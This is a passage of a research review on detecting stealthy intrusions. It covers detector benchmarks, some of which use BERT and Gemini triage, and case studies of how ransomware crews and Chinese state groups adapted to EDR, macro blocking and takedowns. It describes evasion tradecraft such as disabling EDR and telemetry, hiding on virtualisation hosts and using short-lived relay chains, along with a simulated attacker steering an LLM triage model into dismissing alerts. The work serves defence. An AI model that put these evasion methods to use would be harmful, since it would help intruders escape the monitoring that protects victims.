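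In *SENTINEL*, Shoeb, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tried to improve detection with BERT, an older and fairly small language model. They added one component that processes commands letter by letter, to recognise disguised spellings, and another that processes several commands together. They tested the system on 50 malicious commands from public reports about Volt Typhoon and 50 similar but harmless ones. It caught 94% of the malicious commands and wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless ones.

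On more typical data, their detector caught 81.8% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. At those rates, about 8 of 1,008 alerts in the worked example would be true. The test set had only 1,058 commands, so a 0.1% rate is about one false alarm. A test that small can't show whether a detector could reach the 0.0009% rate the example requires. The detector also examines at most an hour of activity at a time, so it would miss the pattern in a slow campaign.

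Shoeb and colleagues also found that rival detectors were much less effective than their accuracy on typical data suggested. BERT on its own classified over 99% of that data correctly but detected only 58% of the Volt Typhoon commands. Harmless commands outnumbered malicious ones by about 15 to 1 in the typical data, so a program that labelled every command harmless would have been about 94% accurate.

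In *On Fair and Realistic Performance Evaluations for Graph-Based Lateral Movement Detectors*, Larroche (2026), of the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, re-tested three well-known systems for spotting an intruder who moves between machines, with discouraging results. The test used complete login records from about 16,000 computers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where a red team had staged an attack. Of about 370 million logins, 702 belonged to the red team, or roughly one in 526,000.

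The best of the three systems had a 98% chance of ranking a malicious login as more suspicious than a harmless one. But averaged over the possible alert settings, only 0.09% of the logins it flagged were malicious, which is hundreds of times better than guessing but still useless to an analyst. Its developers had reported 32%, on a version of the data that left out many harmless logins. Larroche notes that a defender doesn't need to catch every login from an intrusion, because an analyst who finds a few can trace the rest.

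Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, had similar trouble with the Los Alamos records. The software flagged a user's first login to a new machine, which happened about 32,000 times a day. With a limit of 100 false alarms a day, Canale's detectors found the red team only once.

More kinds of logs seem to help. Canale also simulated a company with 200 staff and 35 types of log, and allowed ten false alarms a day. When the software linked weak signals from related accounts and machines, it caught 81% of the attacks that crossed several systems, compared with 62% without linking them. But the simulated company logged everything, so these results are close to a best case. When Canale made the company ten times larger and kept the same limit on false alarms, the share of attacks caught fell by half.

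Two companies have reported results from systems built for live networks. At CrowdStrike, Drew and colleagues started with about 6 billion directory queries from 367 customers over 90 days. Their classifier caught up to 65% of malicious queries with less than one false alarm per customer per day. The average customer made about 180,000 queries a day, so that is a false-alarm rate of around 0.0006%, low enough for the worked example. The company couldn't deploy the classifier at the time, so the researchers used the same approach to find new signatures. About 81% of the alerts from these signatures were correct in the field.

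This is the most encouraging result here, but it is probably weak evidence about the quietest intruders. The researchers discarded common queries and labelled a query as malicious only if the same user had set off a reliable EDR alert within about an hour. An intruder who never triggers EDR would count as harmless in this data, and the classifier would be trained not to flag them.

*Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* (Momeni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that applies loose rules to discard most events and then uses a small classifier to judge the rest. A language model wrote the 20,000 examples used to train the classifier for living-off-the-land activity. That detector reduces 6 billion events a day to about one case a week for a human to investigate. The researchers don't report how many of those cases were real. The number of cases is low partly because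 they set the alert threshold to produce roughly as many as analysts could handle. The case count doesn't measure how many intruders fell below that threshold.

Momeni and colleagues judged large language models too expensive to run on every event. The models can still help at the end of the process, when few alerts remain. In Canale's simulation, versions of Google's Gemini dismissed about 90% of the false alarms they were given. They also dismissed real alerts, which left 31% to 44% of the attacks that the software had detected with no alert. Canale then added fixed rules that sent the most serious alerts straight to analysts. The improved system caught 61% of attacks with about six false alarms a day, but only 17% of the types of attack it hadn't been tuned for.

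Canale was also the only one of these researchers to test a detector against an attacker who adapts. A simulated attacker who could see the model's verdicts and try again got more alerts dismissed. In a small test of the improved system, the attacker failed to hide any of seven attacks, because each had also set off an alert that the attacker couldn't influence. Ongun and colleagues left adaptive attackers to future work, and Shoeb and colleagues disguised their test commands in eight fixed ways. None of these studies tested a detector against a real state hacker who knew about it and was trying to avoid it.

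### What defenders lack in practice

The calculations above assume that an organisation records every command and knows what is normal. Many organisations do neither. CISA's red teams often use publicly known LOTL techniques, and defenders rarely detect them. CISA doesn't say how many networks it tested, but the organisations include federal agencies, which should be better protected than a small water company.

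In many of these tests, the organisation had no baseline of normal activity, so its analysts couldn't recognise unusual activity. Other organisations had not adjusted their detection tools and got more alerts than they could review. Vulnerability scanners and automated maintenance accounts add to these alerts because they routinely perform privileged actions that look suspicious.

Security staff often work separately from the IT staff who run the network, which makes it harder to find out whether an odd command was part of somebody's job. In large organisations an investigation can take several months, and the intruder can use that time to move further into the network.

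EDR may also fail to raise an alert. Its makers may assume that built-in tools are safe, and administrators ask for exceptions so that it won't block their work. CISA's red teams found overly broad exceptions for PsExec, a Microsoft tool that runs commands on other computers. Many defenders rely on lists of suspicious file names and internet addresses, but intruders can easily switch to ones that aren't listed. Some defenders trust every address that belongs to a large cloud company, although anyone can rent one. Apple computers get less attention because people think they are safe and most organisations have few of them.

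Sometimes the evidence was never recorded. Default logging rarely captures enough detail to tell an intruder from an administrator, and routers and older systems seldom offer detailed logs. Some vendors charge extra for detailed logs. According to CISA, certain malicious activity appears only in those logs, so customers who don't pay for them may be unable to see it.

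## What did attackers do when endpoint defences improved?

Real attackers have had to respond to better defences several times since 2015. Microsoft expanded logging for its scripting language in 2015, EDR spread across office networks, and Microsoft blocked a popular kind of malicious attachment in 2022. These changes are rough natural experiments, because the defence changed at a known time and outsiders could see what attackers did next. None of them had a control group, so attackers may have changed their behaviour for other reasons.

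### Microsoft blocks Office macros

A macro is a small program stored inside a Word or Excel file, usually to automate a repetitive task. Criminals emailed documents whose macros installed malware, and persuaded people to enable them. In early 2022, the security company Expel found that 82% of the incidents it classed as leading up to ransomware had started with either such a Word document or a zipped JavaScript file, according to IT Brew's *After some block and forth Microsoft stops Office macros by default* (2022).

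Microsoft announced in October 2021 that it would block an older type of Excel macro, and in February 2022 that it would block VBA macros, the main type, in files from the internet. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* dates the VBA change to 12 April 2022 for people testing early versions, 27 July 2022 for the main release, and January 2023 for the businesses that update most slowly.

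Three security companies measured the result. The email security company Proofpoint counted campaigns, and Computer Weekly published its monthly figures. Netskope measured the share of detected malware that came in Office files, which Dark Reading reported in *In a Post-Macro World, Container Files Emerge as Malware-Delivery Replacement*. IBM tracked spam.

| Measure | Before | After | Reported by |
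|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigns using VBA macros in a month | Just under 70 (October 2021) | About 21 (June 2022) | Computer Weekly |
| Office files as a share of detected malware | 35% (mid-2021) | Under 10% (July 2022) | Dark Reading |
| Spam carrying documents with VBA macros | 2022 level | 93% lower (2023) | IBM |

The criminals kept sending malicious attachments, but in other formats. Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* reports that the number of campaigns using container files (files that hold other files, such as disk images) or Windows shortcuts rose by nearly 175% over the same nine months. Containers were useful because Windows labels a downloaded file as coming from the internet, and the label on the container did not carry over to the document inside. More than half of the 15 groups that Proofpoint saw using disk images began doing so after January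 2022.

Proofpoint's count ended a month before the main release, so criminals were, oddly, giving up macros while most of their targets could still run them. They may have moved early because Microsoft had announced the change, but other things were also changing. The gang behind Emotet, a prolific family of malware, sent so much email that its activity alone produced a spike in old-style Excel macros in March 2022 and a fall in April, so the trend in such a short series can easily mislead.

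The later figures make coincidence unlikely. Proofpoint saw almost 700 VBA campaigns in 2021, but by 2023 macros of either type barely appeared in its data, according to Cybersecurity Dive. IBM saw almost none after March 2023. The three companies have different customers and counted different things, so a change in one gang's habits wouldn't explain a steep fall at all three.

Attackers replaced macros with several techniques. Two criminal groups began hiding malicious code in web-page attachments in mid-2022, and others copied them that autumn. Attackers started using PDF files in December, and then files from OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program. Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* describes this as a shift from fixed routines to constant experimentation, driven largely by the macro block. Some gangs adapted badly, including Emotet's operators, who sent more than 25 million messages in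 2022 but showed what Proofpoint (2023) called "signs of lethargy".

This was displacement, because the attackers changed the file type and went on emailing malware to large numbers of people, which was no quieter than before. The block probably made more work for them, since they had to keep developing new methods, but none of these companies measured how many victims the criminals infected, so the benefit to defenders is harder to estimate than the fall in macros. Some attackers eventually left email too, and by 2025 Mandiant was tracing more break-ins to deceptive phone calls than to phishing emails.

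### PowerShell starts keeping records

In 2013, Campbell and Graeber recommended PowerShell, a Windows scripting language, to intruders. It suited intruders well at the time because Windows kept little record of what a script did, and a script could run in memory without leaving a file for antivirus software to scan.

Microsoft closed much of this gap in 2015 with PowerShell 5, which came with Windows 10. The new version could log the code it ran, including code an attacker had disguised, because PowerShell has to undo the disguise before running it. Windows 10 also began passing scripts to the computer's antivirus software for inspection before they ran.

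Over the next few years, people who wrote attack tools for red teams moved much of their work to C#, another Microsoft language. C# programs can use most of the same Windows functions as PowerShell without appearing in PowerShell's logs. In 2019 PowerShell Empire's developers stopped work on the widely used attack toolkit, saying it had served its purpose of drawing attention to PowerShell attacks. That same year, Microsoft extended its scanning to C# programs loaded in memory.

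That sequence is much weaker evidence of displacement followed by pursuit than the macro case is. Full logging was optional, so organisations turned it on in different years, and many never did. Windows also kept an old version of PowerShell, which did not produce the new records, until Microsoft began removing it in 2025. Intruders on networks with no logging had no reason to change, and PowerShell remained a common tool for intruders of all kinds. The toolmakers who moved away from PowerShell were mostly professional testers, who face the best-defended networks and publish their work. Some may simply have preferred C#. A good test would compare the same group's behaviour on networks with and without the logging.

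PowerShell is already on the victim's machine, whereas an intruder usually has to bring a C# tool along. So where PowerShell logging worked, it pushed attackers away from living off the land and back towards their own software, which gives defenders something to find. The exposure hypothesis predicts this. Attackers could instead switch to built-in Windows commands that attract less attention than PowerShell, which would fit the adaptation hypothesis. Volt Typhoon relied heavily on such commands, but nobody has shown that PowerShell logging was the reason.

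### Spies move to machines that cannot run EDR

EDR spread through large organisations during the 2010s, and in May 2021 an American executive order required federal agencies to deploy it. EDR left two large gaps: edge devices and virtualisation hosts. A virtualisation host is a physical server that runs many virtual machines, which behave like separate computers. A company can install EDR inside each virtual machine, but usually not on the host underneath. Most of the cases below involve VMware, whose host software is ESXi and whose management server is vCenter. Whoever controls vCenter can copy, start or delete any of the virtual machines it manages.

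The best-documented move into these gaps is the BRICKSTORM campaign. BRICKSTORM is a backdoor, a program that lets an intruder return to a machine and control it. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes intrusions that Google's investigators had been working on since March 2025 at American law firms, software providers, outsourcing companies and technology firms. It attributes the campaign to UNC5221, Google's label for a suspected Chinese group, and to closely related groups.

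The investigators often couldn't establish how the intruders had got in, because the victims had deleted the relevant logs long before anyone looked. The surviving evidence pointed to edge devices and remote-access equipment, and in at least one case the intruders had used a zero-day. They installed BRICKSTORM on an appliance, gave it a name that resembled part of the appliance's software, and routed their traffic into the network through it. They then logged in to vCenter with valid credentials, which they had probably captured on the appliance.

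In at least two cases they used vCenter to clone important servers, including domain controllers. A clone is a complete copy of a virtual machine, so a domain controller's clone contains its password database. The clone probably included the original server's security software too, but that software never ran because the intruders left the clone switched off and read its disk from outside. In one log that Yoder and colleagues published, the intruder created the clone and deleted it within half an hour.

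From there they targeted the email of particular people, such as system administrators, developers, and staff working on matters of interest to Beijing. They also downloaded source code, which could help them find new zero-days. They usually kept at least two more compromised appliances in case they lost the one they were using.

The intruders went unnoticed for 393 days on average. The press compared this with a typical figure of 11 days for all intrusions, but 393 is a mean and 11 is a median, and a few very long stays can raise a mean a great deal. Yoder and colleagues don't give the number of cases or the spread. On the other hand, when the earliest logs are gone, investigators can date an intrusion only from the oldest surviving trace, so some stays may have been longer than they appeared. Mandiant points out that many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, which would cover less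 than a quarter of a 393-day intrusion.

In December, CISA published *BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025), written with the NSA and Canada's cyber agency. It reports that the victims were mainly government bodies and IT companies, and describes one intrusion in detail. On 11 April 2024 the hackers used a web shell on a public-facing web server, moved to a domain controller and copied its password database. The next day they reached a second domain controller, on the internal network, and copied that database too. From the second database they got the password of an outside IT contractor, which they used to get into vCenter, where they installed BRICKSTORM. They still had access on 3 September 2025, almost seventeen months later. CISA could not determine when or how the web shell got onto the server.

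#### Did EDR cause the move?

Edge devices would attract spies even if EDR didn't exist, because they face the internet and passwords pass through them. Chinese hackers began attacking Sophos firewalls in 2020, before the federal order. Investigators also see a biased sample. If EDR catches intruders on laptops within days, the long intrusions left to discover will be on appliances, even if no group switched from laptops to appliances.

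The intruders' actions once inside are better evidence. In the intrusion CISA described, they controlled two Windows domain controllers and another important Windows server, yet they installed the backdoor on vCenter. A Windows version of BRICKSTORM apparently exists, but Mandiant has not found it in any of its investigations. The intruders also left the cloned servers switched off, which kept the security software on them from running. An intruder who wanted only the passwords and traffic on edge devices would have had little reason to do all this. These intruders were avoiding endpoint security, and probably EDR in particular.

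This doesn't show that the group had changed its methods, because nobody has published a comparable record of them from before its targets had EDR.

The campaign also fits displacement better than a general turn towards stealth. BRICKSTORM is custom malware, which the intruders would have had good reason to avoid on a laptop with EDR. On an appliance that nobody monitored, they could leave a backdoor running for a year, and the backdoor was built to reinstall itself if interrupted. They also did not imitate the staff carefully. They did most of their cloning between 01:00 and 10:00 UTC, which is office hours in Beijing and night-time in the United States, and vCenter recorded it. They used the compromised appliances to log in to Windows computers, which appliances rarely need to do. Checking for any of this would have produced few false alarms.

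But some of their behaviour was stealthy wherever it took place. Google's investigators never saw them reuse a malware sample or a control address from one victim to another, so defenders could not use those details from one network to detect them on the next. In several cases they removed the backdoor when they finished, and investigators found it only in old backups. Doug Bienstock, one of the investigators, told Assured (2025) that the attackers "really take their time to understand the environment they are in".

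The best direct evidence of adaptation in the campaign comes from one sample at one victim. After the victim had begun its investigation, the intruders installed a new copy of BRICKSTORM on an internal vCenter server and set it to make no outside contact until a date months away. In this case, the intruders clearly became quieter after the defender started looking.

The group, which Google now calls ARMORY CASTLE, has since kept to the same kinds of target. In October 2026, *Suspected Chinese espionage attackers abusing BeyondTrust IT support zero-day* (Greig, 2026) reported that the group had used a zero-day to break into appliances that IT staff use to repair computers remotely, taken every password stored on them, and altered files so that its changes would survive a restart. Investigators traced the first known use of the flaw to 29 August, about seven weeks before the manufacturer disclosed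 it. *ARMORY CASTLE Exploits vSphere* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) reported that the group had also exploited a zero-day in vCenter itself.

Attackers have also begun to interfere with the records that virtualisation hosts keep. In October 2026, CISA warned that attackers were exploiting an ESXi flaw that lets an administrator act without leaving a log entry (Arghire, 2026, *Chinese Hackers Quietly Used Low-Severity ESXi Logging Flaw as Zero-Day*). The flaw had a low severity rating, presumably because it is useful only to someone who already controls the machine, but it is very useful to a spy who plans to stay for a year. One would expect intruders to respond this way if defenders had started reading those logs after the BRICKSTORM reports, although the hackers may have found the flaw earlier and used it because it was available.

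### Ransomware crews switch EDR off

Ransomware crews encrypt a victim's files and demand money to restore them. Because EDR can interrupt the encryption, many crews now try to disable it first. This is common enough that criminals sell ready-made tools for it.

Unlike in the other cases, there is little doubt that EDR prompted this behaviour, because attackers can't disable EDR on a machine that doesn't have it. But criminals were switching off antivirus software long before EDR existed, so EDR may only have changed which software they switch off.

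Disabling EDR is conspicuous because the software may raise an alert about the tampering, and if the attempt succeeds, the machine stops reporting. Whether anyone notices the missing reports depends on which other machines have also stopped. If several hundred of a company's 2,000 laptops stop reporting every evening when staff close the lids, the defender has no reason to suspect one more. But if fifty servers that normally report day and night all stop within ten minutes, there is hardly any innocent explanation except a fault in the EDR service itself.

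It is much less certain how often tampering with EDR gives a crew away. Mandiant's summary of its 2025 investigations doesn't include how many crews disabled EDR or how many of those defenders caught as a result. A proper rate would also be hard to get. Victims tend to call in outside investigators after an attack has succeeded, so the investigators' statistics may leave out attacks that a tampering alert stopped in the first minutes. EDR vendors can count the attempts that their products blocked, but they may no longer be able to monitor a machine once an attempt succeeds. Combining the two sources would mean following the same attacks from start to finish across many companies.

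EDR did make these attackers louder, but the extra noise helps only defenders who can act on it quickly. Ransomware attackers reveal themselves anyway when they demand payment, so even a working alert gives the defender only the time between the loss of EDR and the start of encryption, which may be short. If that is ten minutes at three in the morning, a company whose analysts start work at nine gains nothing, while one that automatically isolates servers that stop reporting might save most of its files.

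Other attackers bypass EDR. Mandiant reports that in 2025 ransomware groups attacked virtualisation hosts and encrypted the storage underneath, which disables every virtual machine on a host at once, whatever security software each one runs. They also deleted backups so that victims could not recover without paying.

### Time or speed?

Spies and ransomware crews have responded very differently to the same defences. An obvious explanation is that spies need to stay undetected for much longer. A spy who wants next year's emails won't get them if anyone notices the intrusion today, but a criminal who needs only two more hours can accept an alert that nobody will read until morning.

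Both spies and criminals attacked virtualisation hosts, which let them avoid EDR. Once there, the spies copied a server and deleted the copy within half an hour, while the criminals encrypted everything. This is fairly good evidence that the defence alone doesn't determine how much noise attackers make. It also counts against the idea that criminals are noisy only because they lack the skill to be quiet, since some of them had the skill to reach the same machines as the spies and were still noisy.

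But a group that needs time can also move fast. CISA's hackers went from a web server to the centre of the network in two days, then stayed for almost seventeen months. Ransomware crews need speed, but they also use built-in tools and stolen passwords, as spies do, and try not to attract attention until they are ready to encrypt. Mandiant found that the criminals who break in now typically hand over to a partner within seconds, which shortens the time they need to stay hidden but doesn't eliminate it.

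A better explanation is how much the attacker would lose by being discovered at that moment. A spy has a lot to lose for as long as the access is useful, while a ransomware crew has a lot to lose only until encryption is about to begin, after which it wants the victim to know. The same crew can therefore stay quiet one day and switch off EDR the next without any change in the defences. This also fits the BRICKSTORM operators' delayed backdoor. The victim had discovered them, so they risked losing all their access, and an implant that did nothing for months was the most likely to survive the clean-up.

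Attackers' responses also depend on the type of defence. The macro block closed a route without needing to detect anyone, and the criminals who had used that route looked for another. They didn't become noticeably quieter or louder. EDR monitors what people do, so an attacker can respond by working where it can't monitor or by disabling it. There is no good evidence that a group gave up in any of these cases, though a small gang that stopped sending macros in 2022 and never came back would have left little trace in anyone's figures.

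## What did state hackers do when their operations were exposed?

When a government or security company publishes an operation's methods, seizes its servers or charges the people behind it, every potential victim can start looking for the group at the same time. The hackers' own government may also decide the operation has become too embarrassing to continue. In three cases, all involving China, investigators watched the hackers before and after exposure.

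### Chinese espionage after 2013

In February 2013 Mandiant published a report that tied years of corporate theft to a unit of the Chinese army. In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese officers with hacking. In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would knowingly support the theft of intellectual property for economic advantage.

*Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by FireEye, which owned Mandiant at the time, identifies 262 break-ins by 72 suspected Chinese groups over this period, 182 of them at American organisations. The number of break-ins active in a month fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016).

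Chinese economic cyber-espionage in the US began to fall in mid-2014, more than a year before China's promise. Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) quoted security executives and government advisers who thought China was keeping that promise, but the criminal charges fit the timing better. So do changes inside China, where Xi was centralising the army's hacking units and punishing officials who used state resources for their own purposes. Some of the hacking that stopped may have been officers' private business. FireEye attributes the fall to a mixture of these causes and doesn't try to separate them.

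The figures for the last few months are also probably too low. A report from June 2016 could not include a May 2016 intrusion that the victim discovered only in 2017. If hackers had become better at hiding, the undercount would be worse, which could explain part of the steep fall in known intrusions.

FireEye looked for changes in method and found none that the groups had in common. One group attacked chemical companies for two years with the same tools and servers. Another used one set of tools from 2009 until somebody published a description of one of them in late 2014. The group then built replacements, some with features to avoid detection, but kept using some of the exposed tools. A third apparently stopped breaking into American organisations and attacked targets in Taiwan, India and Japan, while still using hacked American servers as infrastructure.

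Only the second group clearly became more careful, and it was responding to the loss of a particular tool. The third is a case of displacement. FireEye's evidence therefore gives only limited support to Secureworks' view that indictments and publicity made Chinese hackers more cautious. It is much better evidence that they hacked less, or at least less in ways FireEye could detect.

### Sophos and its firewalls

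Sophos, a British security company, spent five years defending its firewalls against several linked groups in China. *Hunter versus Spy* (Sophos, 2024) says that after the company's first successful response the attackers "brought in more experienced operators". Sophos' *Pacific Rim timeline* gives the detailed record, which is unusually informative because the company could observe some of the attackers' test machines as well as their victims.

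On 22 April 2020 Sophos learned that hackers were using a zero-day to install malware on firewalls whose login pages faced the internet. The malware was supposed to clean up after itself, but on some firewalls a bug stopped it, leaving an odd value where administrators could see it. The next day Sophos sent its firewalls a hotfix, an automatic repair that closed the flaw and removed the malware. The hotfix also made the firewalls send Sophos more telemetry, or records of their activity. Within days, Dutch police took the attackers' main control server offline. Sophos then began adding EDR-like monitoring to its firewalls, which was unusual for edge devices.

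Eight weeks later the attackers returned with another zero-day and a much simpler tool, a web shell. The first malware had contacted an outside server, which the police could seize. The web shell instead waited for incoming commands, and returned an ordinary error message to anyone without the password. The commands came from about 175 addresses in a network that hid their origin.

The exposure may have affected when the attackers used this quieter web shell, but it can't be why they built it. The change looks like a direct response to what Sophos had done, and Sophos points out that many of its earlier countermeasures no longer worked. But its investigators later found a version of the same web shell on a device that probably belonged to the attackers, where somebody had installed it on 9 April, almost two weeks before Sophos discovered the first attack.

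In July 2020 Sophos secretly installed its own monitoring software on firewalls that it believed the attackers used for research. It saw them developing an attack that left almost no trace, then found two organisations they had already attacked with it. Sophos knew the attackers read its support articles, so it hid its fix for the attack among fixes for several minor problems.

Attacks in February 2021 provide better evidence of adaptation. After a twelve-week lull, the attackers returned to firewalls that still had the second flaw. One script switched off automatic repairs every five minutes, and another tried to delete traces of the break-in every hour. The attackers also interfered with the telemetry. They had sabotaged repairs in 2020, but Sophos reports no interference with telemetry in those attacks. The most likely explanation is that they had realised how much the extra telemetry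 revealed.

From 2021 the attackers mostly switched from mass attacks to manual attacks on chosen targets, mainly in Asia. These included government agencies, military bodies and infrastructure companies. Sophos could tell the attacks were manual because file names varied between victims and the hackers cleared logs inconsistently. In 2022 the attackers captured passwords passing through a firewall and used them to copy credentials from a domain controller. At a nuclear regulator they probably used valid credentials to install their tools, and reached the firewall from inside the network. At a government intelligence agency in 2023 they again probably logged in as an administrator, then altered the firewall's upgrade process so that their backdoor would survive new software versions.

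The attackers were still using malware, some of it elaborate, so this was at most a partial turn to living off the land. Exposure may not have caused the change. Sophos was fighting several groups, and at least one of the later attacks, in November 2023, came from a group it had not linked to the earlier ones. The attacks also had different aims, since hackers who want relays need many firewalls and don't much care who owns them, while spying on a particular ministry requires getting into that ministry's firewall.

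In June 2023 the mass attacks came back. The hackers exploited old firewalls, most of which no longer received fixes, apparently to build relays. The attacks were so uniform that Sophos suspected automation. The hackers seem to have been careful where losing access would hurt, but not with devices they could easily replace, so exposure had probably not made them more careful in general. By March 2024 hackers had switched off telemetry and updates on old firewalls that served as relays. Sophos learned of this from someone else's intelligence, so interfering with telemetry may have worked quite well.

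### How the KV-botnet worked

Volt Typhoon also needed relays, and researchers have followed its relay networks through several exposures. Most of the evidence comes from Black Lotus Labs, the research team of the American telecommunications company Lumen. Because Lumen carries a lot of internet traffic, it can see which machines connect to each other even when neither owner has noticed anything.

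A botnet is a set of hacked devices under common control. The KV-botnet, which Lumen traced back to at least February 2022, had two parts. The JDY cluster, about 800 old Cisco routers in an average month, scanned the internet for possible targets. The KV cluster usually had fewer than 100 devices. The hackers operated it by hand and apparently kept it for the more valuable targets that JDY had helped them choose.

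Most devices in the KV cluster were routers and firewalls too old to receive security patches. To take one over, the hackers ran a script that removed certain security programs and any rival hacker's malware. The script then downloaded the KV malware, loaded it into memory and deleted the file. The malware took the name of a program already on the device, opened a random port (a numbered channel for network connections), and changed the device's firewall rules to let traffic through. The device could then pass data to the next one in a chain.

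The victim could see only the last device in the chain. Lumen found hacked Netgear firewalls exchanging data for days at a time with organisations in Guam, including an internet provider. In those organisations' logs, the other end of the connection would have been a small business's firewall.

Volt Typhoon used little malware inside victims' networks partly because it had malware on other people's routers. The operators tried to hide the router malware too, by having the server that distributed it accept connections for only about an hour at a time, at irregular intervals. The malware existed only in memory, so restarting a router removed it, but the hackers could then break in again through the same flaw.

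On 21 May 2023 the operators moved to a new distribution server and infected another batch of Netgear firewalls. Three days later, Microsoft and the agencies published their reports on Volt Typhoon. The operators then stopped for a little over two months, and Lumen saw no new wave of infections until August. That month the operators took over about 100 devices and began contacting organisations in the same sectors as before. They reorganised the botnet in mid-November and began infecting security cameras at the end of that month.

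### The takedown

On 6 December 2023 a judge signed the first warrant allowing the FBI to act against the botnet. The FBI sent commands that deleted the malware from hundreds of American routers and blocked their connections to the hackers' other devices. The Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking* acknowledges that restarting a router would undo the protection and leave the router open to reinfection.

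The operators apparently noticed within two days. On 8 December they worked for eight hours without a break, and the next day for nearly ten. Lumen's *KV-Botnet* counts about 3,000 devices that they contacted between 8 and 11 December while trying to rebuild, compared with a usual monthly total of about 100 infected devices. They targeted roughly a third of all internet-connected Netgear firewalls of that model worldwide.

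That is what the exposure hypothesis predicts. Operators who had limited themselves to an hour at a time lost their access and became far more visible, and the burst of activity revealed more of their infrastructure to Lumen. But they rushed only on the routers, where they were trying to replace a tool. Lumen saw no sign that Volt Typhoon hurried to steal or sabotage anything at its real targets, such as power companies, before it could lose access to them. Most of its stolen passwords presumably still worked there.

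Lumen dropped traffic to the operators' new servers as it found them, in December and again in early January. It saw no further control servers that month and concluded that the KV cluster was no longer working.

JDY survived but shrank from around 1,500 devices to 650. It also went quiet for about fifteen days, probably because the operators were trying to save KV. SecurityWeek's *China's Volt Typhoon Rebuilding Botnet* later reported that Volt Typhoon's botnet had returned with the same core infrastructure and techniques. That fits what happened to JDY, but it would contradict Lumen's account if it referred to the KV cluster.

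Lumen's *Expanded JDY IoT and SOHO botnet enables rapid vulnerability exploitation* reports that JDY again had more than 1,500 devices by 2026. It now included equipment from many manufacturers as well as Cisco, and SC Media's *JDY botnet expands, enabling rapid exploitation of disclosed vulnerabilities* reports that it had become a scanning network in its own right. After two public descriptions of their network and the loss of more than half their devices, its operators had rebuilt much the same thing. Secrecy would have gained them little, because scanning is hard to hide from the machines being scanned and a blocked scanner is easy to replace.

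### Silent Train

Volt Typhoon used a very different system to break into important targets. Lumen's *Silent Train* (October 2026) describes this relay system, which the company had followed privately for three years. The hackers break into several devices when they need them, connect them in a chain, use it and clean up afterwards, rather than maintaining a set of infected devices.

Zetter (2026) reports in *Silent Train* that the hackers use each chain of devices once, against one target, and build another even to return to the same victim. They often spend only minutes or hours inside a network before erasing their tracks. Michael Horka, who led Lumen's research, told Kapko that the hackers could build a new chain from different devices in less than two minutes, and that sessions lasted about four hours on average. These operations involved more than 27 classes of device and software,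 including home routers, login systems and programs companies use to manage their networks.

Because the hackers use each chain of relays only briefly, shared lists of hostile addresses, one of the defender's cheapest tools, become less effective. Suppose it takes a day to identify a relay and circulate its address. If the hackers use the relay for three weeks, other organisations can block it for the last twenty days. If they use it for four hours, the address reaches other organisations about twenty hours after the hackers have finished, and blocking it affects only the router's innocent owner.

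| | KV cluster | JDY cluster | Silent Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Reaching valuable targets | Scanning for targets | Breaking into valuable targets |
| Devices | Usually under 100 | About 800 a month at first; over 1,500 by 2026 | "Close to zero" at any one moment |
| How the hackers use a device | Infect it and keep it as a relay | Infect it and keep it as a scanner | Put it in a chain for one operation, then clean it |
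| Result of disruption | Stopped working by early 2024 | Lost over half its devices, then recovered | No single network to take down |

The hackers used these chains to exploit zero-days in four management products: Versa Director, N-able N-central, Cisco Catalyst SD-WAN and VeloCloud Orchestrator (Zorz, 2026, *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing "Silent Train" relay network*). N-central lets IT contractors run their customers' computers remotely, and the other three manage the connections between a company's offices. A fifth campaign, against Quest KACE, probably used a zero-day too.

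An intruder who takes over such a product can skip most of the work of moving from machine to machine, which is when a well-prepared defender might notice them. Investigators later found web shells that existed only in memory, signs of password theft, and misuse of the products' own features for controlling computers and transferring files. In several cases the hackers had deleted or altered logs.

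The Silent Train hackers used zero-days and web shells, which come from outside the target's systems, so they were not living off the land entirely. Cisco Talos also found custom malware, KeyDrift, on Cisco's product, used by a group whose infrastructure overlaps heavily with Silent Train's. The hackers reduced what they left behind, but they were willing to bring in tools when a target justified it.

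Hackers who left after a few hours may also have kept their access. Horka told Zetter that the hackers stole credentials that could give them long-term access, along with documents about military operations. Intruders lose less by leaving early if they have a working password. Dwell time would still include every day from the break-in until the victim discovered it, even if the intruder was active for only one afternoon.

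### Did the takedown make Volt Typhoon quieter?

Lumen first saw the hackers using Silent Train consistently in November 2023, while the KV cluster still worked. The FBI's operation began in December, so it can't have been the reason for building Silent Train.

An earlier exposure, in the reports of May 2023, might have prompted the hackers to build Silent Train. The reports came out six months before Lumen first saw the system, and the hackers' pause that summer shows that they were paying attention. Six months seems long enough to build a new system, especially for a group with experience of relays. But nobody outside the group knows when the work began, because Lumen can date only the first activity it recognised. The hackers may have started using Silent Train well before then, or planned it for reasons unrelated to the publicity. They had been trying to keep the KV cluster small and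 inconspicuous since at least 2022, so an even quieter system was a natural next step.

The takedown probably did lead the hackers to use Silent Train more. Activity on it grew after the second disruption, in early 2024, when they needed another way to hide their traffic. Part of the growth might reflect closer attention from Lumen, whose researchers had reason to look for a replacement network. Still, the simplest explanation is that Volt Typhoon had two systems, lost one, and moved its work to the other. Without the takedown, it might have kept both for years, as it apparently did with JDY.

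Other groups made similar changes. Lumen's *Lilac Typhoon aboard the Indigo Train* (2025) describes a second Chinese group that had relied on a network of hacked modems and routers and now uses elusive relays that Lumen calls "malwareless". This gives the group an advantage against the FBI's method of deleting malware from routers. In April 2026 the United States and several other governments warned of a wider shift in how Chinese groups use hacked everyday devices to hide their traffic.

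This makes it less likely that one takedown explains the change, but it doesn't rule out exposure as the cause, because a group can learn from what happened to someone else's botnet. Chinese groups may also share suppliers, in which case one supplier's decision could look like several groups independently becoming more careful. No public source has compared whether groups whose networks were never exposed changed at the same time as the others, which would help separate these explanations.

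### Quieter, but still visible to Lumen

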